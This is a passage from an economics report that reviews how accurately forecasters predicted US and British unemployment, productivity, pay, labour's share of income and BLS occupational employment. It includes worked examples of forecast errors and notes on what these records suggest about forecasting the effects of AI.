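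The best-known forecast of the period came from Romer and Jared Bernstein, two of the incoming president's economic advisers. In January 2009 they projected that if Congress passed a stimulus package of just over $775 billion, unemployment would peak at about 8 percent and fall to about 7.0 percent by the end of 2010. Without a package, they expected about 8.8 percent at that point. Congress passed a $787 billion package in February. Unemployment reached 10 percent that autumn and was still about 9.5 percent at the end of 2010, well above what they had projected even without a package.

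Critics took this as proof that the stimulus had failed, but the same gap could appear if the economy was already in worse shape than the projection assumed. Sacerdote noted that actual unemployment rose faster than even the projection with no stimulus, which suggests that the starting point was wrong. Romer and Bernstein were also gloomier than many of their peers. The Fed staff's forecast of an 8.2 percent peak probably assumed a stimulus of only about $300 billion, and Equitable Growth calculated that the full package would have lowered that peak to roughly 6.7 percent. Some private forecasters, though, expected as much as 11 percent without a stimulus. Estimates by CBO and others in Romer's testimony suggest that the package had added between 600,000 and 1.5 million jobs by the summer of 2009. In forecasts of what a policy or a technology will do, an error in the baseline is easy to mistake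 for an effect.

Once unemployment had stopped rising, forecasts became very accurate. In May 2010 the survey's median forecast for unemployment at the end of the year was 9.5 percent, which proved correct (release reprinted by ForexLive, 2010). By then forecasters had accepted that the recovery would be slow.

### 2020: unemployment far below the forecasts

In February 2020, professional forecasters had become more optimistic about jobs and expected unemployment of about 3.5 percent for the rest of the year, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020). Within weeks, governments closed much of the economy to slow the spread of Covid-19, and unemployment reached 14.7 percent in April. Economists could not reasonably have been expected to foresee a pandemic, so the forecasts they made after it arrived are a fairer test of their accuracy.

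In April 2020, CBO (2020) projected that unemployment would average 15 percent over the second and third quarters. Professional forecasters gave their new forecasts in May, in the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020).

| Quarter | Survey, February 2020 | CBO, April 2020 | Survey, May 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, second | 3.5% | 14.0% | 16.1% | 13.0% |
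| 2020, third | 3.5% | 16.0% | 12.9% | 8.8% |
| 2020, fourth | 3.6% | 11.7% | 11.0% | 6.8% |
| 2021, first | 3.6% | | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| 2021, second | | | 8.8% | 5.9% |

The survey's forecast for the end of 2020, made only about seven months ahead, was too high by 4.2 percentage points, nearly as large as the error in the New York Fed's April 2008 forecast but in the opposite direction. CBO's forecast for the third quarter of 2020 was too high by 7.2 points.

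The survey's probability forecasts were no better. In May 2020, its members gave a 65 percent chance that unemployment would average 10 percent or more that year, and it averaged about 8.1 percent. They put the same chance for 2021 at 29 percent, and unemployment averaged a little over 5 percent.

In 2020, forecasters misjudged even a month that had already ended. Economists polled before BLS published its May figures on June 5 had expected employers to cut 8.2 million jobs and unemployment to rise to 19.8 percent, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Job Market Exhibits Modest Healing*. Employers had instead added 2.5 million jobs, more than 10 million above the forecast, and unemployment had fallen to 13.3 percent, according to Beach's (2020) *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release*.

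Part of the unemployment miss arose because interviewers wrongly recorded many people on unpaid layoff as employed. With correct counting, the rate would have been about 16.3 percent, according to CEPR's *Employment Jumps 2.5 Million in May, as Unemployment Falls to 13.3 Percent*. On that measure, the forecast of 19.8 percent was too high by 3.5 points, about half the apparent miss. But the same mistake had lowered April's rate by about 5 points, so unemployment fell in May by either measure. The mistake cannot explain why forecasters got the direction of the jobs figure wrong, because that figure comes from a separate survey of employers.

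The forecasts missed mainly because most of the lost jobs were only suspended. In April 2020, about 18 million of the 23 million unemployed people said their layoff was temporary. Workers laid off in an ordinary recession have to find a new employer, which can take months, but a waiter whose restaurant has closed for six weeks can return to the same job the day it reopens. Employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April and restored 12.6 million of them between May and November, according to Beach (2021). By May 2021, unemployment was 5.8 percent. Large government payments to households and firms probably also helped by supporting spending and keeping employers in business.

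Forecasters had the figures on temporary layoffs in early May, before the survey's members sent in their answers. The outlook was still uncertain, because a temporary layoff becomes permanent if the employer fails, and nobody knew how long the pandemic would last. But forecasters seem to have expected something like the slow recovery after 2009, and their later revisions were small. After the surprise in the May jobs report, economists lowered their unemployment forecast for the end of 2020 by 0.8 points, to 9.5 percent, and for the end of 2021 by 0.4 points, to 7 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Economists Still Expect a Slow Decline in U.S. Unemployment Rate* (2020). The actual rate at the end of 2021 was 4.2 percent.

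Official forecasters were just as slow. In May, CBO projected that unemployment would peak at 15.8 percent in the third quarter and still be 8.6 percent at the end of 2021, according to The Hill's *Unemployment to remain above 9 percent into 2021* (2020). In July, CBO's *An Update to the Economic Outlook* (2020) still projected a third-quarter peak of over 14 percent, although the rate had already fallen to 13.3 percent in May. Fed policymakers also underestimated the rebound. The 17 forecasts in the Federal Reserve's *Compilation and Summary of Individual Economic Projections* (2020) for June implied that output would grow at an annual rate of between 3.1 and 16.3 percent in the second half of the year. It grew at a rate of about 18 percent.

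### 2022 to 2023: the recession that did not come

By mid-2022, US consumer prices were rising about 9 percent a year, and the Fed was raising interest rates faster than it had in decades. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, so employers need fewer workers. Most economists thought that inflation would not fall unless unemployment rose markedly. In June 2022, Fed policymakers' median projection for unemployment at the end of 2023 was 3.9 percent. The median projection rose to 4.4 percent in September and 4.6 percent in December.

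Private forecasters were even more confident. In December 2022, 85 percent of economists in one poll predicted a recession in 2023. Two months earlier, a Bloomberg Economics model had put the probability at 100 percent. Cowen recalled both forecasts a year later in *How Were So Many Economists So Wrong About the Recession?*, when both were clearly wrong. Inflation had fallen substantially, output had grown, and unemployment was about 3.8 percent at the end of 2023. Rekenthaler counts 2022 as only the second false alarm in the survey's history, after 1988.

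The Fed's projection was too high by about 0.8 points, which is a normal error for a forecast made late in one year for the end of the next, as the earlier table shows. The certainty about a recession was unusual. A forecaster who put the probability at 60 percent would have been on the wrong side but could still have been well calibrated, which is impossible for one who put it at 100 percent.

#### Could vacancies fall without unemployment rising?

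These forecasts reflected a disagreement about whether employers could withdraw millions of job vacancies without also laying people off. In early 2022, employers had about 12 million unfilled jobs, or roughly two for every unemployed person. They were raising pay to compete for workers, and the Fed wanted those pay increases to stop.

Economists call the relationship between job vacancies and unemployment the Beveridge curve. Unemployment is usually low when vacancies are plentiful and usually rises when vacancies fall. In July 2022, Olivier Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers argued that the Fed should expect this pattern to hold, because in earlier US episodes vacancies had never fallen substantially from a peak without a significant rise in unemployment. They also thought the pandemic had made it harder to match workers with jobs, so a given number of vacancies now went with more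 unemployment than before.

Andrew Figura, a Fed economist, and Christopher Waller, a member of the Fed's Board of Governors, disagreed later that month. They argued that because vacancies were so high, the curve was very steep, so vacancies could fall a lot with only a small rise in unemployment, perhaps a percentage point or less. They accepted that this had never happened before, but vacancies had never been so high either.

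The arithmetic of the dispute is fairly simple. If *s* is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find work, the unemployment rate settles at:

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

Suppose the separation rate *s* is 1.3 percent and the job-finding rate *f* is 35 percent. Unemployment is then 1.3/36.3, or 3.6 percent, about what it was in early 2022. If employers withdraw enough vacancies, the number per unemployed person falls from 2 to 1.1, or 0.55 times the old figure. If the job-finding rate varies with the 0.3 power of that ratio, a plausible exponent, it falls to 35 × 0.55^0.3, or about 29 percent. Unemployment rises to 1.3/30.3, or 4.3 percent. The effect is small because employers with two vacancies for every job seeker are mostly competing with each other, so removing some vacancies makes little difference to people looking for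 work.

This calculation holds *s* constant. If employers also laid off more people and *s* rose to 2 percent, unemployment would be 2/31, or about 6.5 percent. Figura and Waller assumed that layoffs would stay low. The historical pattern that Blanchard and his co-authors cited came largely from recessions, when layoffs jumped as vacancies fell.

Layoffs stayed low. The vacancy rate, the unfilled share of all jobs, fell from above 7 percent in early 2022 to about 4.5 percent in the second half of 2024. Unemployment rose from 3.6 percent to a little over 4 percent. Figura and Waller were right on the disputed point that vacancies could fall this far without a large rise in unemployment.

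It did not fully confirm their explanation. Matching workers with jobs also seems to have become easier as pandemic disruption faded, which Blanchard and his co-authors had not expected. More people joined the labour force and supply chains recovered, which lowered inflation without higher unemployment. Cowen wrote at the end of 2023 that economists had yet to work out why things had gone so well.

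### Is there a pattern in the misses?

The table gives one forecast of the year-end unemployment rate from each stage of the three episodes. The miss is the outcome minus the forecast.

| Forecast | Forecast rate | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed staff, April 2008, for the end of 2009 | about 5.6% | 10.0% | +4.4 |
| Survey, February 2020, for the end of 2020 | 3.6% | 6.8% | +3.2 |
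| Survey, May 2020, for the end of 2020 | 11.0% | 6.8% | −4.2 |
| Fed policymakers, December 2022, for the end of 2023 | 4.6% | 3.8% | −0.8 |

Forecasters missed the onset of the recessions that began in 2007 and 2020, and predicted one for 2023 that did not happen. The recovery was slower than they expected after 2008 and faster than they expected after the spring of 2020. Unemployment was on average 0.65 points higher than these four forecasts predicted. Adding 0.65 points to every forecast would have reduced the root mean squared error from 3.46 points to 3.40. Four forecasts from hand-picked episodes are a poor guide to how large errors usually are, but they show why economists can't use the direction of past misses to decide whether to raise or lower a current unemployment forecast, for AI or any other reason.

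Within a single episode, though, most forecasts missed in the same direction. Forecasts made from April 2008 to February 2009 all put unemployment at the end of 2009 too low. Forecasts made after April 2020 were too high, even after the jobs report for May. This suggests that the next revision to a forecast will tend to go in the same direction as the last.

An and colleagues tested something close to this rule. If forecasters took in all the news at once, one revision would not help predict the next. But when private forecasters lowered a growth forecast by 1 point between October and April, they tended to lower it by another 0.35 points by the following October. For the IMF the figure was 0.21. In recession years, forecasters revised much faster, and the link between one revision and the next was too weak to distinguish from zero. The statistical evidence for the rule is therefore strongest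 in ordinary years, when forecasts are already fairly accurate.

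## Why were turns in productivity and pay missed?

A recession shows up in the unemployment figures within months, but a change in productivity growth can take years to recognise. Output per hour grows unevenly from quarter to quarter, and only its average growth rate over many years is steady. For US businesses outside farming, that average has changed three times since the Second World War, according to CBO's 2023 review of its forecasting record.

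| Period | Average growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 1948 to 1973 | 2.8% a year |
| 1974 to 1996 | about 1.5% |
| 1997 to 2005 | more than 3% |
| 2006 to 2022 | 1.4% |

All three changes led to errors in forecasts of output. In the late 1970s most forecasters still expected productivity to grow at its earlier pace, so they predicted too much output growth. For several years after 1997 they predicted too little growth and too much inflation. CBO's economists say that nobody fully understands the slowdown of 2006. Such changes usually come from investment, education and new technology, and economists have trouble identifying them until several years later.

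### The computer boom

The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks forecasters how fast US productivity will grow over the next ten years. In *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, Kishor compared three decades of their median answers with the growth that followed.

| Date of forecast | Median forecast for the next ten years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1998 | 1.5% a year | 2.1% to 2.7% a year |
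| 2004 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 1.3% | unknown until 2033 |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | unknown until 2036 |

Gaps of this size matter because growth compounds. After ten years, an hour's work produces 16 percent more if productivity grows 1.5 percent a year, and 31 percent more if it grows 2.7 percent a year.

The errors of forecasters in the 1990s were understandable given the data they had. In February 1997, official figures showed that productivity had grown only 0.7 percent a year over the previous decade. The first estimate for 1996 was 0.8 percent, which statisticians later revised to 2.7 percent. A forecast of 1.5 percent was therefore optimistic at the time, since it implied that growth would roughly double.

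Productivity figures are prone to large revisions because productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked, and statisticians can get both wrong. Suppose they first estimate that output grew 3 percent and hours 2 percent, so productivity grew 1 percent. If they later revise each figure by just half a percentage point, raising output growth to 3.5 percent and lowering hours growth to 1.5 percent, their estimate of productivity growth doubles to 2 percent.

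The 1990s revisions came from new data on hours and from changes in how statisticians measured output, including how they counted software. Until 1999 they treated the software a company bought as something it used up in production, like electricity, so it did not count towards gross domestic product (GDP). They then reclassified it as investment, which does count. CBO reports that this change and new ways of measuring prices were the main reasons estimated annual output growth for 1992 to 1998 rose by 0.4 percentage points.

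CBO's economists raised their ten-year productivity forecast from 1.15 percent in 1997 to 2.7 percent in 2001, once they had the revised data. The survey's median forecast did not change until 2000, although Kishor thinks the computer boom was well under way by 1995. Forecasters answer the survey's ten-year question only in the first quarter of each year, so early 2000 was their first chance to respond to the 1999 revisions.

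Even perfect data would have left forecasters unsure for years. Suppose that productivity growth in a single year typically strays from its trend by 1.5 points. The average of *n* years then typically strays by 1.5/√*n*. If the trend rises by 1.2 points, as it would in going from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, a forecaster who wants the change to be twice as large as the typical noise has to wait until:

1.2 = 2 × 1.5/√*n*, so *n* = (3/1.2)² ≈ 6 years

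By that standard, CBO's economists moved quickly.

The 2004 forecast was just as wrong, and bad data can't explain the error. The published figures already showed the boom clearly, and the forecasters in the survey assumed that most of it would last another ten years. It ended within two. They probably could not have foreseen the date, since economists still disagree about why it ended. But they could have known that the boom was only about eight years old, and that a 25-year run of fast growth had ended abruptly in the 1970s. Both facts were reasons to put wide ranges around the forecast.

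Kishor concludes that forecasters follow the recent past closely and consistently miss turning points. "Consistently" is too strong for this evidence, because ten-year windows overlap and the survey's record contains only two completed turns. Still, gradual learning would produce this pattern. Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 1.5 percent and each year moves it 15 percent of the way towards the latest growth figure. If growth jumps to 2.7 percent and stays there, the estimate is only 2.1 percent after four years. It reaches 2.4 percent after nine years, so it is near its highest just as a nine-year boom ends. If the first year's figure had been 0.8 percent, as it was for 1996, the estimate would have fallen at first.

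Gradual learning can be sensible, because most good years don't last and a forecaster who reacted fully to each one would be wrong far more often. In *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025) studied individual professionals' forecasts at short and very long horizons. They found that forecasters revise their long-run views much as people would if they couldn't observe the trend directly and had to separate it from the business cycle.

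The survey's long-run forecasts were also not very consistent with one another. In standard theory, faster productivity growth makes investment more profitable and so raises real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). Before 2010, the survey's productivity forecast and its implied real interest rate tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.54. From 2011 the correlation was +0.61, as the theory predicts. For years, many forecasters apparently did not work out what their productivity forecasts meant for the rest of the economy.

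The latest turn may be in progress. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in the next survey, in February 2023, the median forecast fell to 1.3 percent. Published figures had just shown productivity falling in 2022, so the members were again following recent data. The median began to rise a year later and reached 1.8 percent in early 2026. Kishor warns that the data may lag further behind than in the 1990s if AI first raises productivity in services, where output is hard to measure. He also notes that enthusiasts talked about a "new economy" years before the data supported them, and some of their projections never came true.

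A very large effect of AI could show up in productivity data fairly quickly, but an effect of the size that most professionals now expect would take decades to detect. Under the assumptions used above, a rise in trend growth of 0.5 percentage points, from 1.3 to 1.8 percent, would take (3/0.5)², or 36, years to distinguish from noise. A rise of 3 points would take one year.

### Britain's missing recovery

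British forecasters made the opposite error. Output per hour grew 2.1 percent a year from 1998 to 2007, and the OBR expected it to return to roughly that pace after the financial crisis. Output per hour grew only 0.6 percent a year from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4 percent from 2020 to 2024.

In his November 2017 Budget speech, the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, said that the OBR had assumed in each of its last 16 forecasts that productivity growth would return to about 2 percent. *Experts strike back*, from CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, quoted the speech. At that Budget, the OBR finally cut its forecast of productivity growth by half a percentage point. Partly as a result, its forecast of total GDP growth over five years fell from 7.5 to 5.7 percent.

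The error also affected forecasts of output. Since 2010, the OBR's growth forecasts for five years ahead had been too high by an average of 0.7 points a year, Reuters reported in 2025. Its forecasts for one year ahead had been too low by an average of 0.4 points, according to extracts from the OBR's evaluation that MNI, a financial news service, published. Other British forecasters also overestimated growth five years ahead and underestimated it one year ahead.

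#### Should the OBR have known sooner?

Chadha (2023), in *The Missing Link Modelling Potential Output at the OBR*, blamed the errors on a "statistical quirk". He argued that the forecasters expected growth to return to its average when they should have studied how productivity was changing.

The blog Mainly Macro (2017) defended the OBR by arguing that its critics were ignoring the 50 years of British history before the financial crisis. The OBR's own economists also pointed out that productivity had rebounded after earlier shocks. Forecasters had reason to distrust the weak data too, because the OECD had found that statisticians tend to revise their first estimates of British GDP growth upwards, according to *Productivity*, a collection of the OBR's past analyses. US forecasters had just learned from the computer boom that early estimates can be too low.

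Both sides have a point, and the disagreement is really about how quickly to give up on a rebound. A forecast that productivity will recover eventually is hard to disprove, because each weak year can be read as a delay. The length of the delay is still evidence. Suppose a forecaster in 2010 was 90 percent sure that the weakness was temporary. If it was temporary, each year had a 30 percent chance of bringing the rebound, and so a 70 percent chance of being weak. If it was permanent, each year had a 95 percent chance of being weak. The odds that the weakness was temporary begin at 9 to 1, and every weak year multiplies them by 0.70/0.95. After seven weak years they are:

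9 × (0.70/0.95)⁷ ≈ 1.1 to 1

By 2017, this forecaster should have thought the two explanations about equally likely, which implies a growth forecast of 1.35 percent, the average of 2.1 and 0.6 percent. The OBR settled on about 1.25 percent, which the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025) describes as roughly halfway between growth before and after the crisis.

These probabilities are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the first one. A forecaster who began 99 percent sure that the weakness was temporary would have needed fifteen weak years to reach even odds. So the OBR's forecasts of the early 2010s are defensible, but the same forecast is harder to defend the sixteenth time. The picture is less clear after 2017, because the pandemic and the 2022 rise in energy prices gave forecasters new reasons to think that weak growth was temporary.

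#### The November 2025 downgrade

OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (November 2025) cut forecast medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 percent. The whole cut came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra equipment does not explain. The OBR had already made five cuts of similar or larger size to its five-year forecasts. On its own, the 2025 cut would have reduced forecast tax revenue by about £16 billion in 2029-30.

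Revised data again played a part. Earlier figures had seemed to show productivity growth rising towards the OBR's assumption after the pandemic, but by late 2025, figures based on the main household survey showed output per hour falling 0.5 percent a year between mid-2023 and mid-2025. That survey had a biased sample, and other measures showed some growth, but no more than in the 2010s. The OBR's economists judged that a rapid rebound was now less likely. They also expected productivity growth to be held back by less foreign trade and by more employment in health and social care, where productivity is relatively low.

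The OBR's new forecast still includes a recovery, with trend productivity growth rising from 0.7 percent in 2025 to 1.0 percent in 2030. AI contributes about 0.2 points by 2030. The forecast is at the top of the range of outside forecasts. In the OBR's two alternative scenarios, growth is 0.5 and 1.5 percent. The slowdown after 2007 was about 1.5 points, three times the gap between the central forecast and either scenario. The OBR changed its forecasts little in March 2026.

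American forecasters in the 1990s were too pessimistic and British forecasters in the 2010s were too optimistic, but both expected an old average to continue after it had stopped applying. As with unemployment, the direction of past errors is no guide to correcting the next forecast.

### Pay forecasts inherit other errors

Forecasters build pay forecasts mostly from their forecasts of inflation, productivity and unemployment, as in the simplified wage equation given earlier, so an error in any of the three carries into the pay forecast. CBO's two-year forecasts of growth in total wages and salaries had a root mean squared error of 1.8 percentage points, the largest of any variable in its review, compared with 1.1 for inflation and 1.0 for unemployment. This slightly exaggerates the difference, because the pay record starts in the volatile late 1970s and the others start a few years later.

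The forecasts were also too high on average, by 0.3 points a year over two years and 0.9 points a year over five. An error of 0.9 points a year leaves the forecast of the national wage bill about 4.5 percent too high after five years. Most of the five-year error came from outside the labour market. CBO overestimated growth in the cash value of output by 0.7 points a year, so it expected employers to have more money to pay out than they did.

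#### British pay in the 2010s

In 2010, the OBR expected real wages to return to their pre-recession level in 2013. By late 2013 it had moved that date to 2018, according to *Take if from me*, a column in The Independent. The OBR then expected pay to grow 2.6 percent in 2014 and a little faster each year, reaching 3.8 percent in 2018. The column's writer, a specialist in how wages are set, called this "much too optimistic". The forecasts implied that pay would rise 18 percent over the five years, but it rose about 12 percent.

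Weak productivity explains much of the shortfall, but the employment forecasts were too low. The OBR's 2017 evaluation of its March 2015 and March 2016 forecasts found that productivity and earnings had grown less than expected, while employment and hours had grown more. Output growth was only slightly below forecast. When output grows about as much as forecast but productivity grows less, hours must grow more than forecast. For example, if output grows 2 percent, hours grow about 1.5 percent when productivity grows 0.5 percent, but don't grow at all when productivity grows 2 percent.

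So a forecaster can be right about output and wrong about both jobs and pay. In Britain, there was more work and lower pay than forecasters expected. If AI raised productivity more than they expected and output did not keep up, there would be fewer jobs than they expected.

The unemployment rate can also mislead pay forecasters. British unemployment had fallen to about 5 percent by 2016, which would normally push up pay. OBR's *Average earnings*, another collection of past analyses, describes other measures its economists considered of spare capacity, meaning how many more people could work. Some suggested more spare capacity than the unemployment rate did, and others suggested less.

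#### American pay before 2020

US unemployment averaged 3.7 percent in 2019, close to its lowest in fifty years, yet hourly pay grew only about 3 percent. The simplified wage equation shows how surprising that was. In December 2015, the median Fed policymaker thought that normal unemployment was 4.9 percent. With expected inflation of 2 percent and productivity growth of 1.5 percent, the equation gives:

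2 + 1.5 − 0.5 × (3.7 − 4.9) = 4.1 percent

As pay kept growing slowly, policymakers lowered their estimates of the normal unemployment rate, and by December 2019 their median estimate was 4.1 percent. Using that estimate reduces predicted pay growth to 3.7 percent, which is still too high. Slightly lower expected inflation and productivity growth could account for the rest of the error. But forecasters had estimated the normal rate partly from pay, so they learned it was lower only after their pay forecasts had failed.

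#### Pay after the pandemic

Between 2021 and 2023 forecasters made the opposite mistake and predicted too little growth in cash pay. Most expected US inflation of roughly 2 percent in 2022, but it reached 8 percent. Employers were also competing for scarce workers, and wages and salaries grew faster than CBO had expected. Real pay still fell because prices rose even faster. A forecaster could therefore have predicted too little growth in cash pay and too much in real pay.

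The OBR traced its repeated underestimates of inflation partly to pay. The labour force had shrunk more than it expected while vacancies stayed very high, so pay kept rising and added to inflation. This pressure lasted longer than the rise in energy prices that had made it worse. The table compares two OBR forecasts for the financial year 2024-25 with the outcome.

| | Forecast in March 2023 | Forecast in March 2024 | Outcome |
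|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in earnings | 1.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Underestimating inflation explains less than half of either miss. If the forecasters had known future inflation and added the difference to their pay forecasts, those forecasts would still have been about 2 points too low. The OBR's economists also cited a shortage of workers, public sector pay rises that were larger than the forecasters had assumed, and workers winning back some of the real pay they had lost to inflation. The wage equation has no term for pay lost in earlier years.

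British real earnings rose 2.4 percent that year, while productivity barely grew or was falling, depending on the measure. Over a year or two, pay can grow much faster or slower than productivity.

### When pay stops following productivity

Most long-run forecasts assume that real pay will eventually grow in line with productivity. This is true only if labour's share of national income stays the same. The reason is arithmetic:

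labour's share = (hourly pay × hours worked) / (price of output × output)

Dividing hourly pay by the price of output gives real hourly pay, and dividing output by hours gives productivity. Labour's share is therefore real hourly pay divided by productivity, and it follows that:

growth in real hourly pay ≈ growth in productivity + percentage change in labour's share

If labour's share falls from 62 to 58 percent over ten years, it shrinks by about 6.5 percent, or 0.7 percent a year. If productivity grows 2 percent a year over that time, real pay grows only 1.3 percent a year. Pay here includes benefits such as employers' contributions to health insurance, and it is adjusted for the prices of everything the country produces. Workers buy a different mix of goods, so their living standards can diverge a little further from productivity.

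The US labour share has stayed within a fairly narrow band since 1965, between 56 and 63 percent of GDP, so assuming a constant share looked safe. Then it fell in the early 2000s. According to CBO's review, forecasters expected wages and salaries to keep growing at their historical average rate, so that the share would stabilise or recover. As a result, their pay forecasts were too high. The share has since recovered part of the loss, and economists only partly understand why it fell. Companies may have moved labour-intensive production abroad, and new technology may have raised the return on capital more than the return on work.

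If the second explanation is right, a technology can cause both a productivity boom and a fall in labour's share. For example, if AI raised productivity growth to 3 percent a year for ten years while labour's share fell from 60 to 54 percent, real pay would grow about 2 percent a year. A forecaster who predicted productivity perfectly but assumed a constant share would overpredict pay at the end of the decade by 11 percent. The wage equation cannot predict this gap, because productivity growth enters it one for one.

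US forecasts for 2026 already show productivity growing faster than pay. CBO's January forecast implied real wage growth of about 0.8 percent during the year, while the survey's members expected productivity to grow 1.8 percent a year over the next decade. If both were right for 2026, labour's share would fall by about 1 percent, or around 0.6 points of GDP. The comparison is rough, because CBO's figure leaves out benefits and the survey's is a ten-year average, but a few years like that would lower the share by several points.

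In Britain, the OBR no longer assumes that real pay will keep pace with productivity over the next few years, because it expects employers to hold pay growth down to rebuild their profits. From 2027 it forecasts cash earnings growth of about 2¼ percent a year and inflation of 2 percent, so real pay barely rises while productivity grows nearly 1 percent a year. In September 2025, statisticians revised their estimate of labour income in the second quarter of that year down from 48.1 to 46.9 percent of GDP, on a narrower definition than the US one, and raised the share going to corporate profits from 14.9 to 15.9 percent. The OBR concluded that companies had less need to rebuild their profits than it had thought, and it now expects labour's share to fall less steeply.

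## How well have forecasts of disappearing jobs done?

US government forecasters have usually predicted correctly which occupations would grow and which would shrink, but they have been poor at predicting by how much. Researchers outside government have predicted far larger effects from automation and offshoring, yet total employment kept growing. But most economists underestimated how large and concentrated the job losses from Chinese imports would be.

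### How BLS projects occupations

Every year BLS publishes ten-year projections for about 800 occupations. BLS's *Employment Projections* describes the six steps its economists follow to get from the whole economy down to individual occupations.

They first project the labour force by multiplying the Census Bureau's population projection for each age, sex and ethnic group by a participation rate that continues the group's past trend. A commercial model then calculates total output from the labour force and an assumed rate of productivity growth, and divides it among consumer spending, investment, exports and government.

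Next, BLS works out how much each industry has to produce. Buying a car also creates demand for steel, so BLS uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. It then uses equations to estimate how many hours of work each industry needs for its output, with a time trend to represent technical change.

The last step divides each industry's jobs among occupations. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections* (Atalay, 2020) gives the example of flight attendants, who were 25.8 percent of workers in scheduled air transport in 2019. BLS economists use their judgement to adjust these shares after reading news stories, interviewing experts and studying past data. They can therefore account for a technology's effect on a particular occupation, as they now do for AI.

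An invented banking industry shows how the later steps fit together:

| | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Units of output | 100 | 120 |
| Workers per unit | 1,000 | 850 |
| Jobs in banking | 100,000 | 102,000 |
| Tellers' share of those jobs | 20% | 14% |
| Tellers | 20,000 | 14,280 |

The industry adds jobs, but the number of tellers falls by 29 percent.

BLS also assumes that the economy will be at full employment in the target year, with unemployment at its normal rate and nobody out of work because of a recession. It does this because students and colleges use the projections to plan years ahead, and a forecast of the next recession would not help them. But this assumption means the method cannot predict technological unemployment, which is lasting unemployment caused by machines doing people's work.

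Suppose new software let the banks above produce the same output with 500 workers per unit. They would need 60,000 people, 42,000 fewer than in the table. The labour force and the normal unemployment rate already fix the total number of jobs, so the calculation puts those 42,000 jobs in other industries. Participation in the calculation follows past trends, so the software doesn't change it either.

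BLS also assumes that technology will change at about its past pace, and warns that its methods are "not designed for extremely rapid structural change". It calls its results projections, meaning plausible paths under stated assumptions, and uses "forecast" only for predictions of what will happen. Most people who use the projections to choose a career probably don't make that distinction.

### How accurate have the projections been?

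Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared BLS projections for about 100 groups of occupations with how each group's share of the workforce later changed. He also tested two sets of scores from academic economists. One rates how easily computers could take over an occupation, and the other rates how easily employers could move it abroad.

| Predictor | Period | Variation in growth explained |
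|---|---|---|
| BLS projections | 2000 to 2010 | 16.3% |
| BLS projections | 2010 to 2019 | 25.6% |
| Automation scores | 2010 to 2019 | 18.5% |
| Offshoring scores | 2010 to 2019 | 6.5% |
| BLS projections and automation scores together | 2010 to 2019 | 33.9% |

Together, the two sets of forecasts explain less of the variation than the sum of what each explains alone, because BLS and the automation researchers picked some of the same occupations. The combined figure also slightly overstates how well they predicted, because Atalay chose the best weights for combining the two after seeing the results. Even with those weights, about two-thirds of the variation remained unexplained.

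BLS's projections look better in its own tests. BLS reports that its economists got the direction of change right for 78 percent of occupations from 2008 to 2018. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* gives a figure of 86 percent for occupational groups from 2014 to 2024. But most occupations grow in most decades. Of the 22 broadest groups, 18 grew between 2014 and 2024, so always predicting growth would have been right 82 percent of the time. Predicting which occupations will grow faster than the economy as a whole is harder. BLS got this right 57 percent of the time in one earlier evaluation and 58 percent in another.

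Errors in forecasting the whole economy also affect the projections. BLS projected that occupations would grow 6.5 percent on average from 2014 to 2024, but they grew 12.9 percent. For 2008 to 2018, it projected 10.1 percent, but they grew 6.7 percent.

The record is weakest for individual occupations in individual places, the level of detail a job seeker needs. The Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) compared national projections with actual growth in 647 occupations in 36 states from 2014 to 2024. The projections missed by 28.2 percentage points on average, while the average occupation grew only 8.3 percent. The correlation between projected and actual growth was 0.23, and the projected direction was right about 60 percent of the time.

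BLS projected growth in some large or familiar occupations that then shrank. In 2010, it projected that the number of telemarketers would grow 7 percent over the decade, but the number fell by almost half. BLS had earlier projected that secretaries, excluding legal and medical ones, would gain 385,000 jobs by 2000. They lost 59,000, which BLS attributed to better office technology and managers doing more of their own routine office work.

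#### Are the projections too timid?

*How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market* (Heppner 2024) finds that BLS usually gets the direction of change right but underestimates total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. Technology caused the largest errors. For example, BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow 23 percent, but it grew 553 percent.

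It seems natural to conclude that BLS should predict bigger changes, but Atalay's results suggest otherwise. He found that when BLS projected one occupation to grow 10 points more than another, it grew 10.8 points more on average. The projections were therefore about the right size for the part of the change that BLS could foresee. The ratio between the spread of actual growth rates and the spread of projected ones follows from that slope and the share of variation explained:

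spread of actual growth / spread of projected growth = 1.08 / √0.256 ≈ 2.1

This is close to Heppner's factor. Actual growth varies about twice as much as projected growth because it includes many unpredicted changes in both directions. Doubling every projection would make the spreads match, but it would raise the typical error by about 12 percent because it would also double the mistakes. A cautious central forecast is reasonable, but BLS publishes it without a range, so readers can't see how much larger the change could be.

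#### Does a simple trend do as well?

BLS has published career outlooks since 1946, at first for returning veterans. The early ones were mostly in words, and some proved wrong. In 1963, BLS expected supersonic airliners to slow the hiring of pilots. The economist Maxim Massenkoff used language models to turn these descriptions into numbers and compared them with later employment. *Which jobs are future-proofed* (Woods and Wong, 2026) reports that, over two decades, employment grew 57 percent in the third of occupations with the best outlook and 12 percent in the third with the worst.

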